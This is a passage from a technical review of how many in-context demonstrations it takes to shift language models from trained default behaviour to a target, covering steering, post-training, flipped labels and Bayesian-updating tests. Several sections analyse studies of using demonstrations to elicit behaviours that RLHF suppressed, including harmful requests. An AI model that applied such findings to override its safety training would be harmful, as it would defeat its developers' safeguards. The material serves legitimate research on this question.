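They also varied the starting point with a method called activation steering. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To find a direction associated with a trait, an experimenter averages the activations for examples with the trait, does the same for examples without it, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding a multiple m of this difference to the activations during a later run strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

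In Bigelow and colleagues' theory, steering acts like a change in λ. They assume that the log-odds of the trait are a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so adding m times a fixed direction changes the log-odds by a·m, where a is the same for every prompt. If a·m is 2.3 nats, steering multiplies the odds on B by ten, as a tenfold increase in the prior odds would.

With the sub-linear growth of evidence described earlier, the log-odds become

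log-odds = a·m + b + g·kʳ.

Here b is the starting log-odds without steering, ln(λ/(1 − λ)), and g is the evidence from the first demonstration. An earlier equation in the paper has minus signs before the prior and the evidence because it uses a reversed sigmoid, while the signs here are for the usual form.

Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for k gives

k50 = (−(a·m + b) / g)^(1/r).

If a·m + b is already positive, the target outweighs the default before the first demonstration and no crossover remains to predict.

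Bigelow and colleagues stop at the crossover, but the formula extends easily to a tolerance. For the least favourable score, the log-odds have to reach ln((1 − ε)/ε) instead of zero, so

k = ((ln((1 − ε)/ε) − a·m − b) / g)^(1/r).

With b = −3, g = 1 and r = 0.5, an unsteered model reaches the crossover at 9 demonstrations and comes within 0.05 of the target at 36. One nat of steering towards the target reduces these counts to 4 and 25, while one nat away from it raises them to 16 and 49. If r were 1, one nat of steering towards the target would lower the crossover by exactly one demonstration, whatever the value of b. With r = 0.5, it lowers the crossover by five demonstrations when b is −3 and by eleven when b is −6. The formula therefore predicts how steering and demonstrations combine, as well as the shape of each curve.

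### What the correlations test

For each model and questionnaire, Bigelow and colleagues fitted four numbers (a, b, g and r) to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 values of k. They tested the fit by repeatedly leaving out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and predicting their results. The table gives the correlations between predictions and observations, averaged where there were several questionnaires.

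| Test | Behaviour | Crossover count |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five questionnaires | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same questionnaires | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same questionnaires | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits with a higher prior weight | 0.87 | not given |
| Sentiment labels with changed meanings | 0.96 | not given |

In the last test, the model classified financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations permuted the labels' meanings. The formula still fitted well with three possible answers, although the model needed far more demonstrations than for the questionnaires. Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, began to match a trait after only a few demonstrations. It might have started with a higher λ or gained more evidence from each demonstration, and the total count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

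The formula fits 725 observations with only four parameters, so overfitting does not explain the high correlations. These are good evidence that the effects of steering and demonstrations add on the log-odds scale. If the effect of steering had depended strongly on k, a formula with separate terms for steering and demonstrations would have predicted poorly at the steering strengths left out of the fit.

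The test checks interpolation between steering strengths, so it does not show that the formula can predict a count in advance. Every fit included all 25 values of k, up to 128 demonstrations, at the neighbouring strengths, so the fitted data already contained examples of the shift. A harder test would fit the first few demonstrations and predict a crossover well beyond them, or measure the evidence separately and calculate k50 from it. Bigelow and colleagues did neither for these models, so their results support the form of the equation more than the numbers in it.

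Predictions can also correlate strongly with observations and still be consistently wrong. If the observed crossovers were 5, 10 and 20 and the predicted ones were 10, 20 and 40, the correlation would be perfect even though every prediction was double the observed value. The close fit to the behaviour curves makes an error of that size unlikely here. But those curves have long stretches near 1, which are easy to predict once the model has shifted and can raise the overall correlation.

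The fitted values of b and g may not equal the log prior odds and the evidence per demonstration. The formula treats the probability of the matching answer as the weight on B, which implies that A never gives that answer. If that were true, a single demonstration would move all the weight to B. But the formula gives each demonstration a finite amount of evidence, so g has to come from the fit and not from the answer rates.

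The early riser example shows this effect. With λ = 0.01, the probability of a yes before any demonstration is 0.108, mostly because it is 0.1 under A. The formula would use 0.108 as λ, which would start the log-odds at −2.1 instead of −4.6. To keep the crossover in the right place, the fit would have to reduce the evidence per demonstration from 2.2 nats to about 1. The formula could then predict k50 correctly even though the starting log-odds and the evidence per demonstration were both wrong.

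One result suggests a link between the gap and the count. The shift to narcissism took more demonstrations than the shifts to the other traits, and moderate steering had less effect on it. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism demonstrations may contain a weaker signal of the trait. That would fit the theory, but they infer the weaker signal from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

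The theory that steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to m fails when steering is very strong. The model's answers become incoherent, and the probability of the matching answer settles at one half, even with many demonstrations. Steering had no clear effect on one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts, so a fitted k50 of 10 does not mean that every set of ten demonstrations brings a model to the crossover.

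In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, using a task with two known structures, a four-by-four grid and a ring, each formed by linking 16 words. The prompt followed random walks along the links, and the model had to continue with a word linked to the current one. When they mixed 100-token stretches from the two structures, the model crossed over to the grid later as the share of text from the ring increased. They interpret the delay as competition between two beliefs, which they think simple copying of earlier word pairs could not produce.

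However, their formula predicts the delay even without competition. It counts only text from the grid as evidence for the grid, so if half the prompt is grid text, the prompt has to be twice as long to provide the same evidence. The fit also gave the grid lower starting log-odds than the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues attribute this to the grid's greater complexity (it has 24 links and the ring has 16), but with only two structures to compare, any other difference between them would explain the result equally well.

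Results from known distributions can also conflict with the simple mixture's prediction. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model received 1,000 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 300, after which the mean changed to 700 and the spread stayed the same. Because the spreads are equal, each number from the second distribution offsets, on average, the evidence from one number from the first. A mixture of only these two distributions, with equal prior weights, would therefore reach the crossover about 1,000 numbers after the change. The mean of the model's predictions instead settled quickly at the new value. The variance took longer to settle and was high during the transition, as it would be for a mixture of two well-separated distributions.

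The model may have learned from its training text that the source of a text can change partway through, which the basic mixture excludes. Such a model would need fewer demonstrations to overcome a long stretch of opposing text than the theorem of Wolf and colleagues guarantees will suffice.

All the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026) tests newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, on tasks with images. It gives each model between 0 and 32 demonstrations and compares accuracy across ten different sets at each k, which measures the variation between sets that δ describes. The sets contain equal numbers of each label where possible, so a rise in accuracy cannot come just from favouring the most common answer. An accuracy curve can show when behaviour changes,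 but predicting the change also requires separate estimates of the prior weight and the evidence.

### What post-training changes

Post-training, which includes RLHF, turns a next-word predictor into an assistant. If it only lowers λ, it raises the number of demonstrations needed. If it also increases the evidence in each demonstration, the number could stay the same or fall. Arora et al. and Wolf et al. reach different conclusions about which happens.

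Arora and colleagues first fitted their Bayesian scaling law to seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks were two reasoning benchmarks, three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. The law's typical error was 16% of the average probability, nearly six times its error on the synthetic GINC text. Across the seven models, the error ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 29% for Gemma 2B. The power law, the bounded power law and the logistic curve had average errors between 16% and 17%, and most differences between formulas were not statistically significant.

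Arora and colleagues then compared the Base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no post-training, with the Instruct version, which has. The fitted prior weights for the questionnaire traits and the harmful requests were lower in Instruct, but with enough demonstrations the weight on the target approached one in both versions. They take this as evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge", and suggest that post-training may use too little computation, compared with pretraining, to change more than the prior.

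Wolf and colleagues repeated their fitting experiment with the base version of Llama 2 13B. The estimated β was 1 to 2 nats per sentence, about a fifth of the value for the chat version, and the ratio was similar for both behaviours. They conjecture that RLHF makes an undesired behaviour less probable but easier to distinguish from the default, so each sentence provides more evidence.

The two findings affect k very differently. Suppose a base model starts at log-odds of −3 and each demonstration adds 0.5 nats. Suppose also that post-training divides the prior odds on B by 100, which lowers the starting log-odds by 4.6 nats.

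| Effect of post-training | Crossover | 95% weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6 | 12 |
| Prior odds 100 times smaller | 16 | 22 |
| Evidence 5 times larger | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 5 |

With both changes, the post-trained model shifts after fewer demonstrations than the base model, although its prior odds are a hundred times smaller. It would need more demonstrations than the base model only if its starting log-odds were more than five times as negative, which in this example means below −15. Sub-linear growth makes the difference larger. With r = 0.5, five times as much evidence from the first demonstration divides the number of demonstrations needed by 25.

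In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the chat model did take longer to shift. After one sentence, the base model already gave some responses of the target kind, while the chat model gave none. If their estimates are right, RLHF must have lowered λ enough to outweigh the fivefold increase in β. The mixture model also predicts a more gradual shift for the base model. The weight on B rises from 5% to 95% over 5.9/β sentences, which is about four sentences for the base model (β = 1.5) and less than one for the chat model (β = 8). This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' description of the base model's shift as smoother.

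Arora and colleagues' evidence for an unchanged gap is weaker than their conclusion suggests. In the formula, the weight on B approaches one for any positive amount of evidence per demonstration, so two models can both reach full weight even if one needs five times as much text as the other. To show that only the prior changed, the fit would have to give both versions similar values of Δ, the evidence per demonstration, which determines how fast the curve rises. Their synthetic experiments also count against a general rule that only the prior changes, because larger amounts of fine-tuning, and DPO, changed the probabilities within each source as well.

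The fivefold increase is uncertain too. Wolf and colleagues used differently prepared copies of the base and chat models, which may explain part of the difference in estimated β. The slope also comes from a formula that gives only an upper limit on the divergence, and the real curve need not follow that limit. Wolf and colleagues leave the effect of RLHF as a conjecture.

The two studies also tested different models and different kinds of demonstration, so each result may be right for its own case. A questionnaire answer shows only a choice between a few options, whereas running text also shows style and wording. Post-training changes a chat model's style considerably, which would increase the gap measured on running text even if the model's opinions stayed the same.

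Post-training can also increase the evidence from a demonstration by making the default more consistent. Suppose it lowers A's yes-rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and λ from 0.01 to 0.001, while the early riser's yes-rate under B stays at 0.9. Without demonstrations, the model's yes-rate falls from 11% to 1%, so the behaviour seems well suppressed. But a yes now provides 4.5 nats of evidence for B instead of 2.2, because it is much less likely under A. If every demonstration is a yes, the crossover falls from 3 demonstrations to 2.

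## Shot counts when a model must abandon a trained habit

Most people who put demonstrations in a prompt don't compute a bound first. They try a few values of k, often powers of two up to the longest prompt the model can process, and record the results. Their counts are still useful for checking the theory if the demonstrations contradict something the model learned in training, because otherwise the default and target distributions already agree and there is no shift to measure.

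### Flipped labels

A common test swaps the labels of a familiar task. The demonstrations label favourable film reviews NEG and unfavourable ones POS, and the experimenter scores the model's answers against the original labels. A model that ignores the swap keeps its usual accuracy, say 80%, while one that adopts it completely scores 20%. Accuracy below 50% therefore means the model follows the flipped labels more often than the original ones. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could fall below chance, while the accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat even when every label in the prompt was flipped.

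Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran the test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 random demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The last column converts the eight-demonstration results into a weight on the flipped behaviour, assuming that A scores as the model does with eight correctly labelled demonstrations and that B always gives the opposite answer to A.

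| Model | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | 8 correct | Weight on flipped labels at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 91.9 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 92.5 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 94.0 | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 | 90.7 | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 | 91.8 | 37% |
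| Gemma-3 12B | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 93.1 | 35% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 84.2 | 25% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 90.7 | 11% |

Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B reached the crossover between 4 and 8 demonstrations, and the other models would have needed more than 8. Within this range of model sizes, size is a poor predictor of how many demonstrations a model needs. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma shifted less than both the smaller and the larger Gemma models.

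For the base version of Llama, comparing flipped with correct demonstrations at each k gives weights on the flipped labels of 6%, 8%, 30% and 65%. The log-odds rise from −2.7 at one demonstration to 0.6 at eight, or about 0.5 nats per added demonstration. At that rate the weight would reach 95% at 13 demonstrations, but the experiment stopped at 8. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because a model that guesses gets the same result. Only the base Llama scores clearly below chance on this task.

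Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, defined as the share of answers that match both the original label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model, even one that had fully adopted the flipped labels.

A task with four labels gives better evidence of a failure. Krishna Kumar's demonstrations for sorting news articles by topic moved every label one place along a cycle, so that articles about world news, for example, got the label for sport. With eight such demonstrations, the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B moved away from the original labelling without adopting the shifted one. It gave the original label to 43.9% of articles, down from 85.6% with correct demonstrations, but gave the shifted label to only 20.8%. The remaining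 35% of its answers matched neither. If the model had only been mixing the two labellings, at most about 14% could have matched neither, since that is its error rate with correct demonstrations.

Accuracy without demonstrations can also be a misleading baseline. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, eight flipped demonstrations raised the same model's accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%, and eight correct ones raised it to 78.4%. Even wrong labels contain information about the format and range of answers. Flipping the labels therefore lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, which a comparison with the 40.6% baseline would miss.

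Adding demonstrations does not always complete the shift. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) gave models as many demonstrations as fitted into the prompt. The models learned flipped labels significantly better than chance, but their performance then levelled off, and their predictions remained much less certain than with the usual labels. The simplest mixture model does not predict this gap, which could arise because evidence grows sub-linearly with the number of demonstrations or because there is a real limit to how far demonstrations can shift the model.

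Kossen and colleagues also found that models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than the usual ones but faster than flipped ones. The mixture model may explain this order. A model almost never uses an arbitrary label by default, so a single demonstration is strong evidence against the default behaviour. Further demonstrations then only have to distinguish between possible meanings of the new labels, none of which starts out much more probable than the others. Flipped labels take more demonstrations because the original meaning starts out far more probable than the flipped one.

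Training can also change how many demonstrations a model needs. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels. Symbol tuning, which trains a model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, restored that ability even though the training contained no flipped labels. This result is consistent with symbol tuning raising the prior weight of behaviours that take a label's meaning from the prompt, as is the difference between the base and instruct versions of Llama in the table. Fine-tuning on the flipped task itself works better than prompting. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to say whether a sequence of steps leads back to its start, with "yes" and "no" exchanged. They did very poorly with demonstrations alone and much better after fine-tuning.

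### Images that contradict expectations

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Kun Wang and colleagues at Princeton University studied habits that cause errors, whereas flipped labels require a model to give answers that would normally be wrong. They edited images so that a familiar object has an unfamiliar property, such as a peacock with three legs. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, often answers that the peacock has two. The demonstrations are other images with correct answers, some edited and some ordinary. Here, A is answering from knowledge about the object, and B is answering from the image.

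In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy on edited images by 15.1 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 27.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter model. On ordinary images, where both behaviours give the same answer, accuracy changed by −1.6 and +2.9 points, respectively. If the demonstrations had taught only the answer format, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on edited images between 0 and 16 demonstrations, by task and number of parameters.

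| Task | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour of an animal | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction an object faces | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Position of two objects | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations, the most tested. The direction of the gains is more reliable than their size. Edited images make up 44% of the benchmark, so the two changes for the 32-billion-parameter version should combine to an overall gain of about 6 points, but the paper reports 9.7.

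Two models of similar size can perform very differently at counting legs. Gemma-4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 21.3% of the edited images correctly without demonstrations and 70.1% with 16, while Qwen3-VL 32B went from 4.2% to 35.8%. Across ten different sets of 16 demonstrations, accuracy on edited and ordinary leg-counting images together had a standard deviation of about 15 points for both models, although some of that is noise from sampling the answers. A shot count based on the average set would therefore leave a high failure probability δ.

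Wang and colleagues also added a sentence supporting the habit, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", directly before the query, and left the demonstrations unchanged. The sentence lowered the leg-counting accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B from 33.0% to 28.9% without demonstrations, and from 53.7% to 51.0% with 16. This fits the theory's account of a single misleading instruction, but the test is mild because the sentence is true of most dogs and does not tell the model to ignore the image.

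### An overridden skill and a missing one

A model that answers "two" for the three-legged peacock may be unable to count legs, or it may be able to count them but answer from habit. Demonstrations should help quickly only if the model already has the skill. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 32B no demonstrations and blocked the parts of the image where the network had encoded what kind of animal it was. Leg-counting accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking an equal number of other parts lowered it to 28.2%. The model therefore had some ability to count legs that its knowledge of the animal was overriding. In the same test, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy to 54.4%.

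The content of the demonstrations also matters. Sixteen demonstrations of counting plain shapes raised accuracy on the animals to 43.5%, about half the gain from animal demonstrations. Prompts of the same length with blank images lowered accuracy to 28.4%. The extra text and answer format alone did not help, so the model was responding to evidence about the task.

Demonstrations did not reliably help with counting larger numbers, however. Wang and colleagues tested this with images of 8 to 16 simple shapes, for which knowledge about animals is irrelevant. For images of 10 and 15 shapes, accuracy was lower with demonstrations than without them. In the mixture model, counting this many shapes correctly is a target with little or no prior weight.

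Tables of numbers allow a longer test of learning from a prompt. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to classify rows of data from fields such as finance and biology, with the column names removed. A model then has no familiar task to recognise and no obvious habit to abandon, so it has to work out the rule from the demonstrations. For comparison, Dong and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, on the same number of examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

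| Method | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 57.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.8 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B after further training | 58.4 | 70.0 | 75.3 |
| Random forest | 59.1 | 71.4 | 77.7 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gained only 1.8 points from 8 to 512 demonstrations and peaked at 64. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept improving, but by less than one point per doubling, while the random forest gained about three points per doubling. The examples therefore contained a lot of information that the language models did not use. A small Qwen model came close to the random forest after Dong and colleagues trained it on about three million synthetic tasks of this kind. As with the hidden rules of Liu and colleagues, the models needed training on such tasks rather than more demonstrations.

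These plateaus are not evidence of how many demonstrations it takes to overcome a habit, even though the curves for o3-mini and for flipped labels both rise and then flatten. The random forest's score shows that the examples did not lack information, and prior knowledge probably did not interfere because the column names were missing.

### Why curves level off at different counts

A curve can also flatten because the later demonstrations are less useful. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 0 to 200 demonstrations. On TREC, a task that sorts questions into 50 types, accuracy barely changed after 50 demonstrations when they were the examples most similar to the query, but it was still rising between 150 and 200 when they were chosen at random.

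Golchin and colleagues explain that the most similar examples come first, so each further one is less relevant. Random demonstrations, by contrast, may not include the right type of question. If all 50 types were equally common, a random set of 50 would miss about 18 of them, and a set of 200 would still miss about one. Whether a model levels off at 50 demonstrations therefore depends on how they were chosen as well as on the model.

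Very long prompts can make answers worse. Wang and colleagues found that the Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 models got worse beyond about 8 to 16 demonstrations. On counting circles, a task with no habit to override, the smallest Qwen3.5 model's score fell from 95.0% with no demonstrations to 23.3% with 16. A conflict with prior knowledge cannot explain this decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is prompt length, since 16 or 32 demonstrations with images can exceed 100,000 tokens. None of the bounds accounts for this effect. In the mixture model, more evidence for B always helps on average, but a real model may get worse beyond some number of demonstrations.

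### Four formulas for the same curves

The levels at which curves flatten have many causes, and the curves' shape is also weak evidence of how a model uses demonstrations, because the four formulas that Arora and colleagues compared fitted their seven instruction-tuned models about equally well. They filled each prompt with as many demonstrations as would fit, then discarded the last tenth of the data because many models degraded near the limit. The table gives the errors, again as a fraction of the average probability.

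| Formula | How behaviour changes with k | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic in log k | Each doubling of k adds the same amount to the log-odds | 0.160 |
| Bayesian law | Each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds | 0.163 |
| Bounded power law | Flat at first, then like a power law | 0.164 |
| Power law | Each doubling of k removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the final level | 0.168 |

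The two power laws come from Anil and colleagues (2024), who reported power-law growth for behaviours that training had suppressed. The differences in error between formulas are small compared with those between models. For Llama 3.1 405B, all four errors lie between 0.088 and 0.091. The formulas differ most for Gemma 7B, with an error of 0.153 for the logistic curve and 0.188 for the power law.

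Formulas with very different implications can fit equally well because they differ mostly where there is little data. Suppose a Bayesian curve and a logistic curve in log k both pass through 50% at 20 demonstrations and 90% at 40. Beyond 20 demonstrations, they are never more than 4 percentage points apart. The largest difference, about 16 points, is at around 8 demonstrations, and adjustable constants for the lowest and highest levels can absorb part of it. Yet the Bayesian curve reaches 99% at 62 demonstrations and 99.99% at 104, while the logistic curve reaches those levels at 86 and 366.

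Filling the prompt with demonstrations adds many data points to the flat end of the curve, where all four formulas agree, and few to the early rise, where they differ. A typical error of 16% is also too large to detect a difference of a few percentage points. A good fit is therefore useful for interpolating between measured counts, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism and can badly misestimate how many demonstrations are needed to meet a strict tolerance ε.

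### How steep curves average into a slow one

Each of these curves is an average over many prompts, and an average can have a different shape from all of its parts. Schaeffer and colleagues used this fact in 2025 to explain a power law for repeated attempts at a problem, rather than for demonstrations. If each attempt on a given problem succeeds with the same probability, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with their number. But the failure rate averaged over many problems can shrink as a power law if enough of them have a tiny chance of success. The easy problems are soon solved, so the remaining failures come mostly from the hard ones.

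The same can happen with demonstrations. Suppose a large set of queries, each with its own kind of demonstration, follow the mixture model exactly. They all have a prior weight λ of 0.001, but the evidence per demonstration, Δ, varies between queries. It follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat, so small values are more common than large ones. Each query crosses over at 6.91/Δ demonstrations. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the crossover as a sudden jump from A to B.

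A query has not yet shifted after k demonstrations if its Δ is below 6.91/k. Under the exponential distribution, the share of such queries is

1 − e^(−6.91/k), which is close to 6.91/k when k is large.

The share of queries that have not shifted is 63% after 7 demonstrations, 9.4% after 70 and 1.0% after 700. It falls to about a tenth with each tenfold increase in demonstrations, which is a power law, although no single query follows one. If every query had the average Δ of 1 nat, all of them would have shifted by 7 demonstrations.

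Later in the curve, the log-odds of the average rise by about 0.69 nats with each doubling of k, as in the logistic formula that had the lowest mean error in Arora and colleagues' comparison. So even when every query is perfectly Bayesian, another formula can fit the combined data better, or evidence can appear to accumulate sub-linearly.

The argument depends on some queries having a very small Δ. If Δ were at least 0.5 nats per demonstration for every query, all of them would cross over by 14 demonstrations and there would be no long tail. With repeated attempts, a fixed, independent chance of success must produce an exponential curve for each problem, whereas the steep curve for each query is an assumption of the mixture model. Averaging could therefore explain a power law in the data, but the power law is not evidence that the individual curves are steep.

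The choice of k depends heavily on what share of queries must shift. In the example, half of the queries shift within 10 demonstrations, 90% within 66 and 99% within 688. With 70 demonstrations, seven times the median, almost one query in ten still does not shift.

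## Tests of whether models update as the theory assumes

If the evidence from demonstrations adds up on the log-odds scale, their order makes no difference, and further demonstrations bring the model closer to the target on average. Several formulas fit the same behaviour curves, so researchers have also tested these assumptions directly, mostly with data simple enough for them to calculate the correct prediction.

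### Imagined data

A model with equal weight on the default and the early riser answers yes with probability 0.5. Suppose it writes the next answer itself before predicting the one after. If it writes yes, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the early riser to 0.9 and the yes-rate to 0.82. If it writes no, they fall to 0.1 and 0.18. The two cases are equally likely, so the average yes-rate is still 0.5. An answer the model generated itself contains no new information, so it should not change the prediction on average. This is the martingale property, and every Bayesian predictor that ignores the order of its data has it.

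Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models update as Bayesian inference would, using Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations and let it continue the series many times. If the model is Bayesian, the average generated value should be the same early and late in the continuation, and the relation between two generated values should not depend on how far apart they are. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian predictor and calculated the range containing 95% of its results.

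| Data | Observed | Imagined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models inside the range, GPT-4 outside it for two of three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly outside |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outside |

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They recognise that the failures on long continuations are their weakest evidence. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each step will do so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. This problem does not arise when the prompt contains real demonstrations, because the model does not build on its own mistakes. The failures on numbers and patients are harder to dismiss, since those continuations were only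 half as long as the observed data.

A third check, more directly relevant to the number of demonstrations, is how quickly a model's uncertainty shrinks. A Bayesian predictor's uncertainty about the coin shrinks at a known rate as it observes more flips. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank more slowly than this, as it would if later flips counted as less than full evidence. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

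### A poor prior or poor updating

A model can give wrong predictions because it starts from a bad prior or because it uses the evidence badly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate the two. They used 50 different wordings to ask open models for the result of a coin flip, and every model favoured heads. Telling the models how biased the coin was hardly helped those without instruction tuning, which mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Example flips in the prompt worked better. Three improved the predictions significantly, but even 100 did not bring them fully to the coin's true rate.

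Gupta and colleagues studied the updating itself using sequences of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian counting did not fit the models' predictions. A version with forgetting fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. Before each new flip, it multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a factor γ below 1, so older flips lose influence. Over a long sequence, the total weight of all flips approaches that of 1/(1 − γ) fully remembered flips.

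| Model | Fitted γ | Equivalent number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviation from Bayesian predictions to poor priors rather than faulty updating. Their fits make this doubtful for long prompts. In the formula with forgetting, the prior fades along with the old flips and has practically no influence after 100 flips, but forgetting leaves a permanent error. With a γ of 0.88, the estimate for a fair coin would still have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points after any number of flips, compared with 5 points after 100 flips for a predictor that weights all flips equally.

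Forgetting need not be a mistake, because the coin really did change, and a Bayesian predictor that expected such changes would also give recent flips more weight. But forgetting changes the number of demonstrations a model needs. Suppose each demonstration adds 0.5 nats, λ is 0.001, and the model multiplies its log-odds by γ before each addition. With a γ of 0.88, it reaches the crossover after 8 demonstrations instead of 14, because the unfavourable prior fades too. But its log-odds can't exceed 0.5/0.12 = 4.2 nats, which limits the weight on B to 98.5%. With a γ of 0.47, it reaches the crossover after 3 demonstrations, but the weight stops at 72%, so the model never comes within a tolerance of 0.05.

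The martingale checks cannot detect this kind of forgetting. With a γ of 0.88, after many flips, each new one moves the estimate 12% of the way towards its result. An estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.56 after heads and falls to 0.44 after tails, so the average is still 0.5, as the martingale property requires. But the estimate ends at 0.49 after heads then tails, and at 0.51 after tails then heads. A model can therefore satisfy the martingale property even when the order of its demonstrations matters. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a model's successive answers to a question, without assuming that order is irrelevant.

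Later work has mostly gone against the strict Bayesian account. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models' beliefs were consistent with each other and whether they matched a known correct answer, and found that the models generally violated Bayes' rule. In a simulated trial reported in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, but the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. If the weak evidence still pointed to guilt, it should have raised the log-odds slightly. Averaging the evidence would produce a fall, because a weak item lowers the mean.

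### When the first demonstrations make answers worse

GPT-3 correctly predicted the last word of 76.2% of the passages in the LAMBADA test without demonstrations. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% with one demonstration and rose to 86.4% with more. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, call this pattern early ascent because the error rises before it falls. Xie and colleagues saw it in one of their synthetic texts and attributed it to the unnatural structure of the prompt. Lin and Lee propose that the first demonstrations can lead the model to use the wrong skill.

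One prompt pairs an English question about the colour of an apple with its Korean translation, then gives an English question about a banana. The intended task is translation, but GPT-3.5 answered in Korean that bananas are yellow. Questions usually precede answers, so the input suggested question answering more strongly than the single example suggested translation.

Lin and Lee's theory describes an ideal predictor trained on groups of linear functions, each group with its own typical inputs. Demonstrations change the weights of the groups and move the functions within each group towards the one demonstrated. If the groups are tight, the weights change first. They prove that early ascent must then occur if the group that best matches the demonstrations has a larger error on the target task than the predictor has with no demonstrations. In one of their simulations, the wrong group kept gaining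 weight up to 32 demonstrations.

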